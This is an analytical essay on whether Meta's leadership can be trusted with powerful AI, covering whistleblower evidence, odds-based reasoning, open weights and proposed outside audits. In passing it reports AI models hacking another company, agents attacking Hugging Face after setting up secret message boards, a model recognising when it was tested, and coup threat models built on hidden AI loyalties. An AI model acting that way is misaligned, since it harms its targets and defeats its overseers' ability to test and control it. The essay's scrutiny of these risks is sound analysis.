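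### Would Meta hide a dangerous test result?

The best evidence is what Facebook told its Oversight Board about cross-check, which the company later admitted could mislead. Sattizahn and Savage worked on the safety of a new product, which is closer to AI testing, but their most serious claims, about deleted evidence, rest on memory. The school districts' allegations about Project Mercury would also be strong evidence if proven, since they would show that Meta stopped a study because it disliked the result.

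Other accounts add less. Arturo Béjar's evidence shows that leaders left a warning unanswered and published figures that missed most of the harm. Wynn-Williams's best example is Zuckerberg's 2018 reply to Senator Leahy, which left out the censorship tools Leahy had asked about. Sophie Zhang mostly described neglect. No court has examined Attaullah Baig's claims about WhatsApp's security.

In most of these episodes, staff concealed problems by avoiding collecting data, narrowing a question or choosing words they could technically defend. Nobody has shown that they invented a result. A company that treated AI this way would probably skip an awkward test or call an ambiguous result low-risk. A missing test therefore deserves about as much suspicion as a favourable result. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted in July 2026 that Meta had not tested its models for manipulation.

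Meta did publish Apollo's unfavourable finding about Muse Spark, which counts against the prediction. A later episode is less encouraging. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, reported that a Meta model had hacked another company days before the essay appeared. In the essay, Zuckerberg argues for open models by citing the response to an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but he doesn't mention the hack by Meta's own model. That incident was already public, but someone who read only the essay would not learn of it.

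AI may also change the incentives. Teenagers' unhappiness did Meta little harm for years, whereas a catastrophe could destroy the company and endanger Zuckerberg himself. He argued in September that AI developers also face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. These are good reasons to expect leaders to act on a danger they believe is real. But many worrying results will be ambiguous, such as a model that gives a novice real help with a weapon in a few trials out of many. Executives who would lose a valuable lead by waiting have a motive to interpret such a result favourably. Liability is also slow. In New Mexico's privacy case, it came years after the statements at issue.

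On balance, the accounts make it considerably more likely that Meta would delay, narrow or soften a finding that a model is dangerous. They are much weaker evidence that it would fabricate a finding that a model is safe.

### Counting the evidence once

Odds can show how far such evidence should move someone's opinion. The numbers here are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often companies hide serious AI findings.

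Suppose a reader starts with a 20 per cent probability, or odds of 1 to 4, that Meta's leaders would hide a serious finding. For each piece of evidence, the reader multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the leaders would hide such a finding, divided by the probability of seeing it if they wouldn't.

Suppose the misleading answer about cross-check has a ratio of 3, and the lawyers' messages about avoiding data on children under 13 have a ratio of 2. The two come from different departments and different documents, so we can reasonably treat them as independent. The new odds are (1/4) × 3 × 2, or 3 to 2, which is 60 per cent. This result depends heavily on the starting odds, since a reader who started at 1 to 9 would reach only 40 per cent.

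If a reader treats five overlapping accounts as independent and gives each a ratio of 3, the odds become 3⁵ to 4, or 243 to 4, and the probability rises to 98 per cent. If all five accounts in fact repeated the same documents, the last four would add nothing, and the probability would be 43 per cent.

| Illustrative case | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent pieces of evidence | 1/4 × 3 × 2 | 60% |
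| Five overlapping accounts, wrongly treated as independent | 1/4 × 3⁵ | 98% |
| Five accounts that all repeat one source | 1/4 × 3 | 43% |
| Five accounts, each after the first adding a little (ratio 1.2) | 1/4 × 3 × 1.2⁴ | 61% |

The accounts of Meta overlap a good deal. The newspaper series, the Oversight Board's review and, as Hendrix reported, some of the questions New Mexico's lawyer asked Zuckerberg all stem from Haugen's cross-check documents. Béjar described much the same experience to the Senate in 2023, to a Santa Fe jury in February 2026 and to an Oakland jury that August. The Oakland testimony, which Wilkins reported as news, should change very little about how far readers trust Meta if they had already counted his Senate testimony. Sattizahn and Savage took part in the same joint disclosure.

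Cross-examination and disclosure at a trial can still make it more certain that a document is genuine and means what the witness says. That can justify a higher ratio for the episode, but the verdict doesn't count as an additional witness account.

Even being certain that an episode happened may barely change the odds. If an honest company would probably have done the same thing, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. For example, most large companies have lawyers review sensitive reports, so proof that Meta's lawyers did so is weak evidence by itself. The messages in which a lawyer helped a researcher avoid learning about young children are stronger evidence.

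### Would it accommodate an authoritarian government?

Wynn-Williams's documents on Project Aldrin, which Zuckerberg led himself, bear directly on this prediction. They show that the company was prepared to offer China censorship tools and its users' data. Because the deal fell through, they can't show whether Zuckerberg would have made every concession.

Facebook did give way in Vietnam. The Washington Post reported in 2021, citing people familiar with the decision, that Zuckerberg personally agreed to censor more anti-government posts after the ruling Communist Party threatened to take the service offline. Facebook said it wanted to keep its services available to the millions of people who relied on them. That reason has some merit, but it would apply equally if a government threatened to block an AI agent that people used every day.

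Meta is unlikely to offer its best models in China soon. In his essay, Zuckerberg supports American export controls on chips and argues that the United States and its allies must lead. A government whose citizens already use Meta's apps is more likely to test the company. It might demand that Meta's agents refuse to discuss the opposition, or that Meta hand over what people had told them. The private mode Zuckerberg promises would make it much harder for Meta to hand over conversations, because it could not read them, but would not stop Meta from censoring an agent's answers. Axios reported that Meta's current policies let it train its AI on nearly every interaction with its assistant, though Meta has added an incognito mode.

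Of the three predictions, accommodation has the strongest support, including the best evidence about Zuckerberg personally. Its main weakness is that the China documents are about a decade old.

### Would its leader use AI to seize power?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research group Forethought, argues that a very small group, or even one person, could use AI more capable than people to take over an established democracy. A conventional coup needs many people's cooperation, but AI systems could replace those people. A shorter newsletter version, *AI-enabled coups*, names the leaders of frontier AI projects among the most likely plotters, along with heads of state and military officials. It identifies three dangers: an AI workforce loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people's exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

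None of the seven whistleblowers offers evidence that Zuckerberg would attempt a coup. His 2016 share plan shows how much he wanted to keep control of his company, but many founders want that without wanting to take over a government. The whole record should probably raise our estimate of the chance that he would attempt a coup only slightly.

The accounts are more useful on opportunity. Each disclosure came from an employee who saw something wrong and objected. If AI systems did most of the work of engineers, researchers and moderators, fewer people would be in a position to see wrongdoing. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises a related concern about AI that companies use only internally: power could become concentrated without anyone noticing if a company's internal governance gave no warning.

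It also describes how a company could gain such power without intending to, if a government came to depend on its AI for critical operations. Zuckerberg's proposal that AI companies lend officials their engineers and unfinished models would help protect infrastructure but could also increase that dependence.

Individual control makes unusual decisions of every kind more likely. Some could be good, since Zuckerberg presumably doesn't want to die in a disaster and could halt a project that a committee would let continue. But one company can speed up the whole industry by releasing a model, whereas it can't make the others pause by halting its own work. That is a reason to prefer shared control, whatever one thinks of Zuckerberg's character.

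### What sceptics can say in Meta's defence

Several witnesses had reasons to resent Meta, and Wynn-Williams had a book to sell. These motives cast more doubt on her memories than on her documents, and not every witness spoke out for money. BuzzFeed News reported that Zhang turned down a severance package of about $64,000 because accepting it would have barred her from criticising the company.

Some of the evidence is also old. Project Aldrin dates from before 2018, and a chief executive can learn a lot in a decade. But Sattizahn worked at Meta until 2024, Reuters published the chatbot rules on children in 2025, and two researchers in his group lost their jobs in 2026. The age of the evidence therefore weakens the prediction about authoritarian governments much more than the one about hiding test results.

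Meta has changed many of the people and policies involved. Sandberg has left, Instagram has stricter defaults for teenagers, and the AI group has a written safety framework, which Facebook's News Feed never had. But Zuckerberg chose the new people, and some of his changes bypassed safety advice. After Donald Trump's election victory, he replaced his policy chief, put a close friend of Trump's on the board and cut back moderation (Fortune, 2025). Meta's safety advisory council, a group of outside organisations, complained that the company had not consulted it first. In a letter quoted in MediaPost's *Safety Council To Meta*, the council called this "a troubling precedent" for how the company weighs safety in major decisions.

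In July 2026 Dawn Song, Meta's vice-president of AI research, joined more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies in asking the US government for a way to slow development, according to Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*. Her signature is an encouraging sign that senior researchers at Meta can disagree publicly about policy, though signing a statement is much less risky than disclosing a test result.

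Perhaps the best defence of Meta is that there was a lot to leak because Facebook studied its users a great deal and let staff read one another's work. A rival that never asked teenagers how they felt would have no such findings to leak. The number of leaks therefore can't show that Meta is worse than other companies, and punishing it for doing research would discourage companies from studying their users. What Meta did with the findings is fairer evidence. By Savage's account, it became harder for researchers to report similar findings after the leaks.

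Meta's rivals have behaved badly too. The Los Angeles jury found both Meta and YouTube negligent, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after setting up secret message boards. This is a good reason to distrust the whole industry, and it lowers the ratio for any behaviour that most companies share, but it doesn't make Meta's assurances more reliable.

The companies still differ. When OpenAI found that its Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities, it announced restrictions on using the model even internally. *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) notes that in September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all called for "pacing" AI development, and Zuckerberg did not. However, a public call requires very little of a company, and by Zuckerberg's account Meta had already delayed Muse for months without waiting for anyone else to do the same.

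### Does spreading AI widely prevent concentrated power?

Zuckerberg's theory is a different answer to all these worries. Under it, outsiders don't need to trust him much if everyone has superintelligence, because people and their agents will keep any one company in check.

Mike Masnick, the editor of Techdirt, agrees with Zuckerberg that centralised AI is dangerous but considers him the wrong person to fix it. Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) blames Zuckerberg more than anyone for closing off the open web, and recalls that Facebook sued a company that built on its service. That company, Power Ventures, let people see several social networks in one place. Its users had given it permission to log in for them, but in 2016 an American appeals court held that it broke a computer crime law by continuing after Facebook told it to stop. A personal agent from one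 of Meta's rivals would need similar access to be useful on Facebook. Meta has legitimate security reasons for controlling who logs in, but the same power would let it shut out an agent that a user had chosen.

Masnick also suspects that Zuckerberg became concerned about the dangers of concentrated power only after Meta fell behind in AI. Masnick may well be right about the motive, but the motive doesn't affect whether the theory is correct.

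Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decentralised AI for decades, raised a more basic objection. He replied that even if power were balanced among the system's users, Meta would still control the system if it hosted and licensed all the agents (Shimabukuro, 2026). Zuckerberg partly concedes this in his essay, writing that having several leading developers whose models have different values would improve the balance. If safety depends on rival companies, giving everyone an agent from Meta is not enough.

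Zuckerberg's plan for distributing computing power would also leave some people with much more than others. Everyone would get a free version, and people who wanted more would bid for extra capacity at auction. He says this would direct computing power to whatever people collectively find most valuable. But a rich person could outbid a poor person who needs the capacity far more. Yank-Jacobs adds that Meta is one of five companies that own about two thirds of the world's computing power, so it would both own a large share of the scarce resource and run the auction.

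Open weights are a better answer. Once people have downloaded a model, Meta can't recall it, secretly change it or cut off a user it dislikes, even if Zuckerberg or a successor abused their position. On the day the essay was published, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, which can run on a personal computer, and said it would later release the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2. Axios described the two as the largest American open models.

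But this protection covers only the models Meta has already released. Zuckerberg has promised to open "some" models, which leaves him free to keep the strongest. He writes in his essay that the most dangerous scenario is for leading companies to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, yet Meta has made no binding promise not to do so. Anyone who has the weights of a very large model also needs many expensive chips to run it at scale.

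Irreversibility also makes a mistake more serious. If Meta wrongly rates a closed model as safe, it can withdraw the model or add safeguards, but it can't do either for copies on other people's computers. Open weights therefore reduce the need to trust Meta with power but increase the need to trust its safety tests before a release. Platformer's Casey Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, objects that Zuckerberg treats safety as a matter of who has AI, when the more urgent question is whether anyone can control it. Giving more people a model that its makers can't control doesn't make it controllable.

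### What outside checks could replace trust

Meta's current commitments are mostly voluntary. In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies signed a safety statement at the White House, which Yank-Jacobs says Zuckerberg wrote. President Trump called it "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it. Meta has also created four political action committees to fight state regulation of AI and planned to spend $65 million in 2026, according to Platformer. Meta is asking for trust while opposing some of the rules that would make trust less necessary, though companies have fair reasons to prefer one national rule to fifty different ones.

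*The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on balancing power in a society with advanced AI, proposes independent oversight bodies that could subpoena evidence. It also proposes that those who deploy AI should owe a legal duty to the people it affects, much as directors owe one to shareholders. Subpoenas matter in Meta's case because much of what outsiders know about the company came from leaks or lawsuits, usually years after the events.

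Different assurances need different checks.

| What Meta asks outsiders to believe | A check that doesn't rely on its word |
|---|---|
| A model's risk is low | Evaluators whom Meta does not choose publish a list of tests in advance, then publish every result |
| The released model is the one that passed | Evaluators record a digital fingerprint of the weights and compare it with the released version |
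| Most computing power serves people, not self-improving AI | Auditors inspect data-centre records |
| Agents serve their users | Auditors look for hidden loyalties, and Meta publishes governments' demands |
| Independent directors review each release | Shareholders other than Zuckerberg elect those directors |

Publishing the list of tests before running them would do the most to prevent the kind of concealment the whistleblowers describe. If Meta dropped an awkward test or stopped a study after seeing the result, outsiders would notice. The fingerprint would guard against another substitution like the one in Llama 4's rankings. Some of these checks could start now without a new law, since Meta already hires evaluators and could give them the right to publish.

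The checks have limits. Muse Spark often recognised when Apollo was testing it, and no known audit can reliably rule out a hidden loyalty. Inspectors would need access to the models Meta uses internally, because Meta could do a great deal with a model before releasing it. Tests find only what somebody thought to look for, so employees would still need a safe way to report what the tests missed. California's SB 53 protects a small group of safety staff who make such reports. Extending that protection to contractors and other employees would help, if people still do enough of the work to notice when something is wrong.
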